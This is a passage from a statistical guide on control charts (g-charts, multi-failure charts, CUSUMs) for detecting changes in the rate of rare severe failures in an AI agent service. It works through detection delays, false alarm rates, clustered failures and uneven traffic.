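The g-chart detects an increase in failures sooner than the weekly p-chart only when failures become about nine times as frequent or more. For smaller increases the p-chart is faster, even though it fits rare events poorly. Benneyan's claim that gap charts are better for detecting rising rates therefore does not hold for a chart of single gaps.

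*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) set four kinds of chart to have similar false alarm rates and counted the patients treated before each one signalled. When an event rate of 1% rose to 3%, a p-chart took 600 patients on average and a CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence, took 320. The g-chart in this comparison could not detect increases because its lower limit was at or close to zero.

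A probability limit would have helped only somewhat. The tightest possible limit signals when two patients in a row have the event. At a baseline of 1%, this gives a false alarm about every 10,000 patients and takes about 1,100 patients to detect the rise to 3%. That is still nearly twice as many patients as the p-chart needed, and the p-chart also had fewer false alarms.

The reason is that one short gap contains little evidence. The probability of a gap of exactly g tasks at the raised rate, divided by its probability at the baseline rate, is

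θ · ((1 − θp0)/(1 − p0))^(g−1).

If failures become θ times as frequent, a gap of any given length becomes at most θ times as likely. Even two failures on consecutive tasks are only twice as likely after a doubling as before it, so no single gap can be strong evidence that failures have doubled, though it can be strong evidence of a tenfold rise. A weekly count is better at detecting moderate rises because it combines several failures, and multi-failure charts and CUSUMs combine them more efficiently.

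Zwetsloot, Mahmood and colleagues make a related objection to lower limits. Short gaps are the most likely under an exponential distribution, so a lower limit flags the gaps that a stable process produces most often. They recommend using only an upper limit for exponential data. For users who want to detect shorter gaps, they recommend a different distribution, with its peak away from zero. But if an agent's failures occur at random, another distribution would fit the gaps worse. A lower limit still has a known false alarm rate and signals more often as failures become more frequent, but it does so slowly.

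For a large service, where failures are rare per task but happen many times a day, a daily p-chart is clearly better than a g-chart. At 200,000 tasks a day, the baseline is 20 severe failures a day. A daily p-chart that signals at 34 failures would have a false alarm about once a year and would detect a doubling of the failure rate in a little over a day. The tightest possible g-chart, which signals only when two tasks in a row fail, would have a false alarm every 500 days and take 125 days to detect a doubling.

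A service with 200 tasks a day averages one severe failure every 50 days. No choice of α will let the chart detect a doubling of the failure rate within a few months unless the operator accepts about one false alarm a year. Realistically, the operator can use the chart only to catch very large rises.

### How much the delay varies

The number of failures a chart takes to signal varies widely around its average. For a chart whose points each have an independent probability α of a false alarm, *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives the standard result that the chance of no false alarm in t points is (1 − α)^t. After a real change, the same formula applies with α replaced by q, the new chance that a point signals. The median number of failures to a signal is then ln(0.5)/ln(1 − q), and the 90th percentile is ln(0.1)/ln(1 − q), each rounded up.

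| Failure rate compared with baseline | Mean time to signal | Median | 90th percentile | Failures at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (false alarm) | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 6.3 years | 461 |
| 2 times | 251 days | 173 days | 19 months | 231 |
| 10 times | 10 days | 7 days | 24 days | 47 |
| 100 times | 3 hours | 1.6 hours | 8 hours | 5 |

These figures are for the agent service with a limit of 50 tasks. Half of all doublings in the failure rate produce a signal within six months, but one in ten takes more than a year and a half. The chart tests each gap separately, so a doubling that has already gone unnoticed for a year will take another 251 days to detect, on average.

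False alarms are just as irregular. An operator whose chart gives one every 2.7 years on average has a 31% chance of getting one in the first year. Some statisticians therefore prefer to control the chance of a false alarm within a stated period. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), a paper on charts for variance, quotes Yashchin's 1985 remark that users typically want a high probability, such as 0.99, of getting through a period like a work shift without a false alarm.

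The agent service has about 18 severe failures in a 90-day quarter. For a 90% chance of no false alarm in a quarter, (1 − α)^18 must equal 0.9, so α is about 0.006 and a doubling of the failure rate takes seven months to detect. For a 99% chance, α falls to 0.0006, the limit falls to five tasks, and detection takes almost seven years, so few operators would choose it if they saw both detection times.

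### Two-sided charts that go quiet after a small worsening

Many g-charts have both a lower and an upper limit, with the same value of α on each side. These charts can take longer to signal after a small increase in the failure rate than when the rate hasn't changed.

The agent service's limits of 50 and 52,980 tasks illustrate this. While the service is stable, the chart gives a false alarm every 100 failures on average, half of them for gaps that are too short and half for gaps that are too long. If failures become 15% more frequent, overly long gaps become much rarer and overly short gaps only slightly more common, so the chart takes 125 failures on average to give an alarm. That average returns to 100 only when the failure rate has doubled. The effect is smaller in days because failures arrive sooner, but the average wait still rises from 500 days to 544, and it drops below 500 only when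 failures are about a third more frequent.

Morais calls such a chart ARL-biased (ARL is the average run length). On an unbiased chart, the average run length is longest when nothing has changed. A chart with three-sigma limits is an extreme case of bias because it has no usable lower limit. For the agent service, it signals about every nine months while the service is stable, but would signal only about once in 20 years after the failure rate doubled.

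Morais removes the bias by choosing the two limits together. For a baseline of one failure in 10,000 tasks and an average of one false alarm every 200 failures, the equal-tailed limits are 25 and about 59,900 tasks, and the unbiased limits are 44 and 74,319. If a gap lands exactly on a limit, the software signals with a probability chosen for that limit to make the average run length exactly 200. The unbiased chart detects a doubling of the failure rate after about 114 failures, compared with about 200 for the equal-tailed chart.

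Most of this gain comes from shifting false alarms from long gaps to short ones. About 88% of the unbiased chart's false alarms are for short gaps, compared with half on the equal-tailed chart. As a result, the unbiased chart is slower to detect improvement. At a baseline of one in 1,000, Morais compared it with a nearly unbiased design that Lingyun Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2004. The unbiased chart's average run length was 151, versus 166 for the earlier design, when the failure rate rose by 50%, and 38 versus 30 when the rate halved.

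Removing the bias in run length does not remove the bias in the number of tasks before a signal. *A comparative study of ANI- and ARL-unbiased geometric and CCCG control charts* (2020) designed a chart that is unbiased in the number of items inspected, and found that neither it nor the chart unbiased in run length was better for every size of change. For exponential data, *Phase II Exponential Charts for Monitoring Time Between Events Data* compared equal-tailed charts with charts that are unbiased in time to signal, using limits estimated from data. When the limits were adjusted to give each operator a high probability of reaching the intended time between false alarms, the unbiased charts performed better while the process was stable.

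The bias matters less to an operator who notes which limit a point crossed. The time until a point falls below the lower limit always gets shorter as failures become more frequent. The bias appears only when the average also includes false signals of improvement. For severe failures, it is simpler to treat the two limits as separate charts.

### How long a clean stretch shows that a fix worked

A g-chart is better at detecting improvement than deterioration. Neuburger and colleagues recommend using it alongside other charts to judge whether an effort to reduce rare events has succeeded, although a CUSUM was faster at detecting improvement too.

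Suppose the agent service adds a safeguard, and the operator counts tasks from that moment. If the safeguard has no effect, the rule of three gives a 5% chance that the first 15 days pass without a failure. The chance is 1% for 23 days and 0.5% for 26.5 days, the chart's upper limit.

Each task without a failure adds evidence that the failure rate has fallen, so the evidence from a long gap has no upper limit, unlike the evidence from a short one. A run of 26.5 days without a failure is 14 times as likely if the safeguard halved the failure rate as if it did nothing, and 118 times as likely if it prevented nine failures in ten.

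An operator who restarts the count after each failure and waits for a clean stretch of U tasks will wait on average for

((1 − p)^(−U) − 1)/p tasks,

where p is the failure rate after the fix. The table applies this to two limits.

| Effect of the fix | Average wait for 15 clean days | Average wait for 26.5 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 days | 2.7 years |
| Failures halved | 35 days | 131 days |
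| Failures cut by 80% | 21 days | 47 days |
| Failures cut by 90% | 17 days | 35 days |
| Failures eliminated | 15 days | 26.5 days |

With the stricter limit, the chart takes 131 days to detect that the failure rate has halved, about half as long as it takes to detect a doubling with the same α. The service has about 13 severe failures in that time, compared with 100 in the time it takes to detect a doubling. The first row is a warning that 15 clean days will occur within about three months even after a useless fix, if the operator keeps restarting the count.

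One failure soon after the fix doesn't prove that it failed, and restarting the count throws away the days before it. The operator can instead decide in advance on a longer period and a maximum number of failures. At the baseline rate, each of these results has a 5% chance of occurring:

- no failures in 15 days
- at most one failure in 24 days
- at most two failures in 31 days
- at most three failures in 39 days

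If a fix halves the failure rate, it has a 22% chance of passing the first test and a 46% chance of passing the last. To have an 80% chance of confirming a halving, the operator needs a test of about 97 days that allows at most 12 failures. Running the tests in turn until the fix passes one would raise the chance of a false success above 5%.

A few test runs without damage are even weaker evidence that failures are rare. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on the same office tasks and recorded how often they caused damage. The upper end of the 95% interval for the damage rate was 36.9% for tasks with no damage in 8 runs, and 20.6% for tasks with no damage in 16. On one task, agents caused damage in 4 of 32 runs. If that is the true rate, eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time.

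A fix can also look effective because of its timing. Teams tend to add safeguards after an unusually bad stretch, and the next stretch would probably have been better even without them. The operator should therefore compare the failure rate after the fix with the long-run rate, not the rate in the weeks that prompted the fix. Before judging the fix, the operator should also allow time for slow-to-surface failures from the clean stretch to come to light.

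If the fix ships in the same week as a new model, a stretch without failures cannot show which of them helped. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests modelling failures as a recurring process whose rate depends on factors such as the model version, tools and memory policy, so that developers can compare performance before and after a corrective action. Separating the effects of these factors requires enough failures under each combination, which a service that fails once every five days will rarely have. It is easier to release the fix and the model a few weeks apart.

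## Detecting a change sooner with multi-failure and CUSUM charts

A g-chart with a lower limit of 50 tasks takes 251 days on average to signal that the agent service's severe failures have doubled. Much of that delay comes from judging each gap on its own. Suppose three gaps in a row last 1,500, 1,200 and 1,800 tasks. In a stable service, gaps that short have probabilities of 14%, 11% and 16%, so none is unusual on its own, and all are far above the limit. But the chance that three gaps in a row total 4,500 tasks or fewer is only 1.1%. A total that low is nearly six times as likely after failures double, whereas no single gap can become more than twice as likely.

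Accumulating evidence also helped with the escalator maintenance records analysed in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, where fault-free periods and repair times had become shorter. A chart that judged each point separately missed the change, even with limits loose enough to give a false alarm every 50 points. A chart that accumulated evidence across points could signal by the 16th point, even with limits strict enough to give only one false alarm in 3,000 points.

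An operator can pool evidence by waiting for several failures before plotting a point, or by keeping a running total that changes after every task.

### Waiting for several failures

A *multi-failure chart* plots the number of tasks it takes to collect r severe failures, then starts counting again. With r = 1 it is an ordinary g-chart. The probability that the r-th failure comes on exactly the k-th task is

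P(X = k) = C(k − 1, r − 1) · p^r · (1 − p)^(k−r),

where C(k − 1, r − 1) is the number of ways to place the other r − 1 failures among the first k − 1 tasks. This is the *negative binomial distribution*, which gives the chart its other name. The chart signals worsening if a block of r failures takes n tasks or fewer.

A chart with r = 3 can signal only at every third failure. Albers therefore allows it three times the false alarm risk each time, so that charts with different r can be compared fairly. In general, each block of r failures gets a false alarm risk of rα, and the average number of failures between false alarms is r/(rα) = 1/α for every r.

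The limit n then follows from the chance of at least r failures in n tasks. For rare failures this is a Poisson probability with mean m = np0, and for r = 3 it is

1 − e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2).

With α = 0.005, this has to equal 0.015, which gives m = 0.508 and n = 5,080 tasks. The chart signals when three failures arrive within 5,080 tasks, although they normally take about 30,000. If failures double, m becomes 1.016, and each block has an 8.3% chance of signalling. A signal then takes 12 blocks on average, or 36 failures and about 180,000 tasks. With r = 5 the limit is 16,200 tasks, and detecting a doubling takes 22 failures and about 110,000 tasks.

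The table gives the average wait for a signal at the agent service when the change comes at the start of a block. All four charts have a false alarm about every 2.7 years.

| Failure rate compared with baseline | r = 1 (limit 50) | r = 3 (limit 5,080) | r = 5 (limit 16,200) | r = 10 (limit 54,250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 446 days | 238 days | 166 days | 111 days |
| 2 times | 251 days | 90 days | 55 days | 39 days |
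| 5 times | 40 days | 6.4 days | 5.5 days | 10 days |
| 10 times | 10 days | 1.7 days | 2.5 days | 5 days |
| 100 times | 3 hours | 3.6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |

These charts also compare better with the weekly p-chart, which detects moderate rises sooner than a g-chart does. If false alarms come every 16 months, the weekly p-chart takes 46 days to detect a doubling, the chart with r = 3 takes 50 days and the chart with r = 5 takes 35 days.

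### Choosing r

The smaller the increase an operator wants to catch, the larger r should be. Albers gives a rule of thumb for the best value:

r ≈ 1/[α(2.6θ + 2) + 0.01(4θ − 3)].

For a doubling at α = 0.005, the rule gives 12 and the exact calculation gives 10. The difference hardly matters, because the delay changes slowly near its minimum. For a fourfold rise, both give 5.

Albers still suggests an r of 3 to 5 in most cases. At r = 5, the number of failures needed to detect a doubling has fallen from 100 to 22, and raising r to 10 saves only about six more. A large r is a bad choice if the rise is bigger than expected. The best chart for a 50% rise at α = 0.001 has r = 33, so after a hundredfold rise an operator using it would have to wait for 33 severe failures before the chart could signal. Larger blocks also need a longer baseline.

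Even with a small r, the operator has to wait for the block to fill, and the averages in the table understate this wait. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* that published delays give multi-failure charts a hidden head start, because they usually assume that the change comes just as a new block begins. If a block has already run past its limit, it can no longer signal, and the next failures only complete it. With r = 3, about 60% of the stable service's blocks pass 5,080 tasks before their first failure. If failures become a hundred times as frequent at that point, the chart needs six failures to signal instead of three.

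An operator who knows when a change is coming can avoid most of this problem by starting a new block when the new model goes live.

### A running total after every task

A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, updates after every task instead of in blocks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and the version for yes-or-no outcomes is the *Bernoulli CUSUM*. The operator picks a raised failure rate p1 that the chart should detect quickly, then after each task calculates the ratio of the outcome's probability at p1 to its probability at the baseline rate p0. Mousavi and Reynolds derive the chart from this ratio in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*.

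A task that ends in a severe failure has probability p1 at the raised rate and p0 at the baseline, so the ratio is p1/p0. For a task without one, it is (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). If tasks are independent the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each task therefore has a weight w:

- after a severe failure, w = ln(p1/p0)
- after any other task, w = ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

The running total S starts at zero and changes after each task:

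S = max(0, S + w).

The chart signals when S reaches a threshold h. S can't go below zero, because otherwise a long period with few failures would make it negative and delay the signal when failures later rose.

To detect a doubling of the agent service's severe failure rate, we set p0 to 0.0001 and p1 to 0.0002. Each severe failure adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the CUSUM, and every other task subtracts 0.0001. About 6,930 clean tasks, or three and a half days of them, therefore cancel one failure.

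The table tracks S through the invented history used to show how g-chart limits work, with six more failures added at the end. The threshold is 3.97, which gives the same false alarm rate as the g-chart with a limit of 50 tasks.

| Failure | Task number | Gap | S just before the failure | S just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,210 | – | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 18,455 | 12,245 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 21,300 | 2,845 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
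| 4 | 25,871 | 4,571 | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 67,402 | 41,531 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 69,950 | 2,548 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 69,988 | 38 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 77,640 | 7,652 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 80,740 | 3,100 | 1.44 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 82,940 | 2,200 | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| 11 | 87,740 | 4,800 | 2.12 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 89,640 | 1,900 | 2.63 | 3.32 |
| 13 | 92,240 | 2,600 | 3.06 | 3.75 |
| 14 | 93,740 | 1,500 | 3.60 | 4.30 (signal) |

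After failure 2 the total is 0.69. The 2,845 tasks before failure 3 lower it by 0.28, to 0.41, and failure 3 raises it to 1.10. The long gap before failure 5 returns the total to zero. The two failures 38 tasks apart, which set off the g-chart, only raise it from 1.13 to 1.82. The CUSUM signal comes from the last six gaps, which are all shorter than average but far longer than 50 tasks.

The usual estimate of when the rate changed is the last moment when S was zero. Here that is just before task 67,402, so an investigator would look first at what changed around then. The estimate is rough because there are so few failures.

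A multi-failure chart with r = 5 would have signalled sooner on this history, because failures 6 to 10 took 15,538 tasks, just under the limit of 16,200. But if the operator had started counting blocks one failure later, failures 7 to 11 would have taken 17,790 tasks, and that block would not have triggered a signal. The CUSUM doesn't depend on where the blocks start.

### Setting the threshold

A standard approximation estimates how often a given threshold produces false alarms and how long it delays a real signal. Let H be the threshold plus a third of ln 2, a correction for the total jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it. In a stable service S changes by −0.0000307 per task on average, before the floor at zero, and after a doubling by +0.0000386. Then

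tasks between false alarms ≈ (e^H − H − 1)/0.0000307

tasks to detect a doubling ≈ (H − 1 + e^(−H))/0.0000386.

With a threshold of 3.97, H is 4.20. The first formula gives about two million tasks, and the second gives about 83,000 tasks, or 42 days and 17 failures.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling | Failures before that signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 days | 18 days | 7 |
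| 3 | 11 months | 29 days | 12 |
| 3.97 | 2.7 years | 42 days | 17 |
| 5 | 8 years | 55 days | 22 |

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows linearly. Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms about three times as rare and adds less than two weeks to the delay. On a g-chart, the same reduction in false alarms would triple the delay. The CUSUM's advantage is therefore largest for an operator who wants few false alarms. At one false alarm every 100 days, the g-chart detects a doubling of the failure rate in 26 days and the CUSUM in 18. At one every 2.7 years, the g-chart takes 251 days and the CUSUM takes 42.

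### Choosing the increase to detect

The other setting is p1. Mousavi and Reynolds explain that if the failure rate has already risen to exactly p1 when charting starts, the CUSUM needs the fewest tasks on average to detect the rise, among charts with the same average number of tasks between false alarms. If the rate rises later, the chart is optimal for a slightly different rate, so they don't consider the precise choice of p1 critical.

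A large mismatch between the rise a CUSUM is designed for and the actual rise does matter. A CUSUM designed for a tenfold rise adds 2.30 for each failure, and about 2,560 clean tasks cancel that increase. With a threshold of about 6.4, it has the same false alarm rate as before. It detects a tenfold rise in 2.2 days, compared with 3.5 for the CUSUM designed for a doubling, but it takes 87 days to detect a doubling, which is 45 days longer. For severe failures the design for a doubling seems the better choice, because it allows about two more failures before detecting a tenfold rise but 18 fewer before detecting a doubling.

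Operators who don't want to calculate settings can look them up in *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart*. It has tables for 18 baseline failure rates between 4% and 0.1% and five sizes of increase, and a method for extending them to a rate of one failure in 10,000.

The total can also start partway to the threshold, usually halfway, when the operator has a reason for suspicion, such as a new model or an untested fix. This is called a *head start*. For a rise from a baseline of 1% to 2.5%, Saccucci and colleagues calculated that a head start of half the threshold cut the average detection time from 527 items to 335, while the average time to a false alarm fell only from 29,249 items to 27,880. If the failure rate at the agent service doubled with a model update, starting the total at about 2 would shorten the wait for an alarm from 42 days to 27. The chemical company DuPont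 ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day with head starts.

### Updating only at failures

Updating S after each of 2,000 daily tasks is trivial for a computer but tedious on paper. Since S only falls between failures, it can cross the threshold only at a failure, and so the operator can do the arithmetic then. This form is the *geometric CUSUM*. For the agent service the rule is

G = max(0, G + 6,931 − gap),

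with a signal when G reaches about 32,800. In the history above, G is 30,610 after failure 13, and failure 14 adds 6,931 − 1,500 to make 36,041, so the signal comes at the same task.

Chang and Gan (2001), in *Cumulative Sum Charts for High Yield Processes*, proved that the geometric and Bernoulli CUSUM charts are equivalent, yet concluded that the geometric one was more sensitive. In their later comparison, both charts gave a false alarm about every 30,000 items. When the rate rose from 3 to 18 defects per 10,000, the geometric CUSUM detected the rise after 1,018 items on average, and the Bernoulli CUSUM after 1,514. Saccucci and colleagues found that the difference came from the starting point. A geometric CUSUM that starts at zero behaves like a Bernoulli CUSUM that has just recorded a failure, so the geometric chart had a head start. With matching starting points, the two charts always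 signal at the same item. Some of the published simulation results were also wrong. One average delay given as 1,331 items is 1,439 when calculated exactly.

Unequal starting points also explain why, in the figures for the agent service, the multi-failure chart with r = 10 appears to detect a doubling in 39 days while the CUSUM, which is supposed to be optimal, takes 42. The 39 days assume that the rate doubles at the start of a block, and the 42 days assume that it doubles when the CUSUM's total is zero, its worst starting point. If the rate doubles at a random moment, the chart with r = 10 takes about 46 days and the CUSUM about 37.

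When someone discovers an old failure, the operator inserts it at the task where it happened and recalculates the CUSUM from there, which could produce a signal that should have come weeks earlier. Waiting until every outcome is certain would be worse. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) compares charts of hospital results. The Bernoulli CUSUM there counts each patient only 36 time units after surgery, so its signals come late. The paper's continuous-time alternative for detecting a doubled failure rate rises by ln 2 as soon as a failure is observed. At the agent service, a clock-time version would add 0.693 per failure and subtract 0.2 a day.

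Like a t-chart, the clock-time version is accurate only while traffic is steady. *Bistable by Construction*, a 2026 paper on monitoring agents, notes that an ordinary CUSUM subtracts its fixed amount once per observation, so its behaviour doesn't depend on how fast an agent acts. The paper contrasts this with monitors that have a fixed half-life in clock time, which can fail when agents run faster or slower than the designer assumed.

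*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) already uses CUSUMs within a single run to detect when an agent's behaviour has departed from that of healthy runs. A chart of severe failures across tasks is instead meant to detect that the agent has become more dangerous overall.

### How the charts compare in practice

The most useful direct comparison is the hospital study by Neuburger and colleagues. For an event rate of 1%, they set the four charts to give a false alarm about once every 14,400 patients. The p-chart grouped patients in batches of 200 and used runs rules as well as three-sigma limits. The CUSUM was designed to detect a doubling of the odds.

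| Change in event rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM | g-chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 patients | 990 | 750 | cannot detect |
| 1% to 0.5% | cannot detect | cannot detect | 1,500 | 2,400 |

The CUSUM was the fastest at detecting both the increase and the decrease. It was still the fastest when the real change differed from the one it was designed for. The g-chart missed the increase because it had no usable lower limit. The study assumed a known baseline and a change at the start of monitoring, but simulating later changes made little difference.

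The same study gives a real example of deaths within 90 days of bowel cancer surgery at one hospital. The baseline death rate was 3%, and there were about 30 operations a month. The CUSUM signalled a rise in month 9, after about 350 operations, and the EWMA signalled in month 12. The p-chart never crossed its three-sigma limits, and a run of eight points above its centre line gave a signal only in month 13.

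The *EWMA*, or exponentially weighted moving average, pools evidence by giving older observations less and less weight. After each observation x, the operator updates the average E to (1 − k)E + kx. Neuburger and colleagues used k = 0.01, which gives the current patient a weight of 1% and a patient 100 places earlier 0.4%. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, an average with this k would be almost zero nearly all the time. The operator could use a much smaller k or average the gaps between failures instead. Gan designed EWMA charts for the gaps between rare events and compared them with CUSUMs. The CUSUM was optimal for the change it was designed to detect, and the EWMA was slightly less sensitive.

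The CUSUM also generally outperforms two older methods from health surveillance. One is the Sets method, which Chen proposed in 1978 for monitoring birth defects. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (Sego, Woodall and Reynolds, 2008) tested it and two modified versions against the Bernoulli CUSUM, measuring detection delay without assuming that the change happened at the start of monitoring. The CUSUM did better in all but a very few cases. The second method is the scan statistic, which signals when too many failures fall within a recent window of fixed length. *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates* found that the CUSUM tends to detect increases better than the scan statistic.

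### Objections to the CUSUM

The main complaint about the CUSUM chart is that it is hard to read. Anyone who runs the service can make sense of a gap of 38 tasks, but not a CUSUM total of 3.32. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* says that the values have no intrinsic meaning beyond their direction, and Neuburger and colleagues rate the CUSUM the hardest of their four charts to construct and interpret.

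The textbook chapter recommends that people who understand the process well choose the baseline, the size of change to detect and the threshold. Its default threshold of 3.5, for detecting a doubling or halving of the failure rate, is meant for baseline rates around 1%. It would also work at the agent service, because at low rates the chart's behaviour depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the rate. There it would give a false alarm about every 20 months and detect a doubling in 36 days.

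A more serious objection is that a chart sensitive to a doubling of the failure rate is just as sensitive to a baseline set at half the true rate. If the operator estimated one failure in 10,000 from ten failures and the true rate was 1.84 times that, which is within the 95% interval, the CUSUM would signal about every 53 days with no change in the agent. The g-chart would falsely signal worsening only every ten months. Neuburger and colleagues cite evidence that charts of the gaps between events tolerate a poorly estimated low rate better than the CUSUM does. Repeated early CUSUM signals may therefore mean that the baseline needs correcting, though the operator should rule out a real rise first.

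A CUSUM is easier to read in a more familiar form, and Neuburger and colleagues mention drawing its limits on a chart of observed minus expected events. In the invented history, the service had six failures in the 16,100 tasks after failure 8, compared with 1.6 expected at the baseline rate. A manager can understand that comparison, and it conveys most of what the CUSUM shows.

Another option is to show a g-chart beside the CUSUM. The textbook chapter favours presenting two or more charts together. The g-chart shows every failure and how long the service went without one. It responds a few hours sooner than the CUSUM to a hundredfold rise, and a long stretch without failures can reveal an improvement. The CUSUM is there to detect moderate increases. Two charts produce more false alarms than one. If each gives a false alarm every 2.7 years, the pair gives one roughly every 16 months, but an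 operator can offset this by raising the CUSUM's threshold.

### Why a doubling takes a dozen failures to establish

A better chart could not detect a doubling in many fewer failures than the CUSUM's 17. After a doubling, each failure adds 0.693 to the total, and the average gap of 5,000 tasks before it subtracts 0.5, which leaves 0.193 per failure. Since e^0.193 is about 1.21, each failure multiplies the odds of a doubled rate over an unchanged one by only about 1.2. Multiplying the odds by ten, the rule of thumb for strong evidence, takes twelve failures.

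In general, a failure adds on average

ln θ − 1 + 1/θ

when the rate has risen by a factor of θ. For a 50% rise this is 0.072, so a ratio of ten takes about 32 failures. For a threefold rise it takes about five, and for a tenfold rise two. These are averages, and a lucky or unlucky run of gaps can make the evidence build faster or slower.

Rearranging the same failures cannot add to this evidence. Saccucci and colleagues cite a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that the CUSUM is optimal for detecting a one-sided change, and note that no other procedure has been shown to beat a well-designed CUSUM. An operator can get a signal sooner by tolerating more false alarms. With one false alarm every 100 days, the CUSUM signals a doubling of the failure rate after about seven failures. But a signal after seven failures is weaker evidence and more often wrong, so it justifies reading the transcripts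 but doesn't prove that the agent has got worse.

At 2,000 tasks a day, the 17 failures take six weeks to accumulate. At 200 tasks a day they take 14 months, and the service will probably be running a different model by then.

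## Clustered failures, uneven workloads and many charts at once

The false alarm rates and delays calculated so far assume that every task has the same chance of a severe failure and that failures are independent. In agent work, one faulty tool can cause several failures within minutes, traffic rises and falls, and the share of dangerous tasks changes. The calculated rates also do not hold if failures depend on how the system is monitored.

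### Failures that come in clusters

Suppose an update to the agent service's file tool makes it return the wrong folder, and one task in 20 then deletes something it shouldn't. At 2,000 tasks a day, a severe failure happens about every 14 minutes until someone fixes the tool. The g-chart signals when the next failure comes within its limit of 50 tasks, so it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of signalling at the second failure, about half an hour after the update. A third failure would probably give another signal for the same cause.

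Clusters like this make signals much more frequent even when the overall failure rate is unchanged. Suppose four in five causes produce one severe failure each and the fifth produces three within a few dozen tasks. The average is 1.4 failures per cause, so at the baseline rate a new cause arises every seven days and a cluster every 35. The g-chart then signals about every five weeks, compared with every 1,000 days if failures were independent. The CUSUM is less sensitive to small clusters. Three failures together add 2.08 to its total, about half the threshold of 3.97, and it takes six failures to reach the threshold from zero.

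Some evidence suggests that agent failures are linked. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a run of 500 tasks in which an agent failed 142 times. When a program compared the failures' descriptions and diagnosed causes, 81% of the failures closely resembled at least one later failure, and half resembled at least five. This shows that the agent repeated its mistakes, but not that the mistakes came close together. If random tasks keep exposing the same fixed weakness, the gaps between failures still follow a geometric distribution. Failures cluster when their cause comes and goes, such as a tool outage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites work showing that agents running the same model often fail together, which is a reason to expect clusters in a service that runs many copies of one model.

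A signal from a cluster is useful if the cause is still active and someone can remove it. Walberg, Frøslie and Røislien (2008), in *Local Hospital Perspective on a Nationwide Outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infection*, looked back at an outbreak in Norwegian hospitals. A g-chart of the days between infections at one hospital would have signalled in early January 2002, and a chart of monthly infections would have signalled in February. The national health institute declared a national outbreak in mid-March. The source was a contaminated mouth swab.

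SAS nevertheless advises against using rare-event charts to monitor clusters, such as cases of a contagious disease. If a process always produces clusters, even when stable, the chart would signal constantly, and most signals would give no new information. The chart at the Norwegian hospital signaled correctly because the cluster there was a departure from normal.

### One incident per cause

The usual fix is to count one incident per cause, dated to the first harmful action. In the example above, the baseline becomes one incident in 14,000 tasks, and the g-chart's lower limit at α = 0.005 rises from 50 tasks to 70. If causes arise independently, the calculated false alarm rate is correct again.

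A chart of incidents does not show how many failures each one contains. Suppose the clusters grow from three failures to ten. The average rises from 1.4 failures per cause to 2.8, so severe failures double, but the incident chart shows no change. An operator can watch for this by plotting the number of failures per incident in a second chart below the main one.

If the operator merged all failures that looked alike, most of those in the *DeepEdu-F* run would become a few incidents, and a weakness that caused harm every week would produce only one point. It is safer to merge only failures that come from the same specific fault, such as one broken version of a tool, and occur before that fault is repaired. A failure after the repair starts a new incident.

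Deciding whether failures share a cause takes time because someone has to read the transcripts. The operator should therefore plot every failure on the g-chart, so that it signals immediately, and use incidents for the CUSUM, which is meant to detect lasting changes.

### Checking whether failures cluster

A simple check is to compare the variance of the monthly number of failures with the variance expected if failures were independent. The ratio of the first to the second, φ, is about 1 for independent failures at a constant rate. For the clusters in the example, φ is the average of the squared number of failures per cause divided by the average number per cause, or 2.6/1.4, about 1.9.

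Self-driving cars show similar values of φ. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 *disengagements*, occasions when a test car on California roads left autonomous mode, from December 2017 to November 2019. After allowing for mileage and a trend, φ was 2.03 for Waymo, 2.99 for Pony AI, 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the usual standard error is too small when φ is above 1. Multiplying by √φ raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016, and the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero.

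Woodall warns that this extra variation can greatly increase false alarms and says the best way to adjust control charts for it is unresolved. A high φ doesn't prove that failures trigger one another, because changes in traffic or in the kind of work also produce it.

### When traffic changes

A t-chart on calendar time can't distinguish a rise in the agent's failure rate per task from a rise in its workload. If traffic doubles to 4,000 tasks a day, severe failures arrive every two and a half days on average instead of every five, even though the risk per task hasn't changed. The t-chart, with its lower limit of 36 minutes, then falsely signals worsening every 251 days on average instead of every 1,000. A CUSUM that subtracts a fixed amount per day would signal in about 42 days.

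This can happen even when total traffic is constant. Suppose 90% of the 2,000 daily tasks arrive during eight working hours. Most severe failures then occur in those hours too, closer together than they would at a steady rate, and the t-chart gives about 2.4 times as many false alarms as intended.

Counting tasks solves both problems. If the operator wants to keep a time scale, each stretch of time can count in proportion to its traffic:

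adjusted gap = actual gap × (traffic during the gap / baseline traffic).

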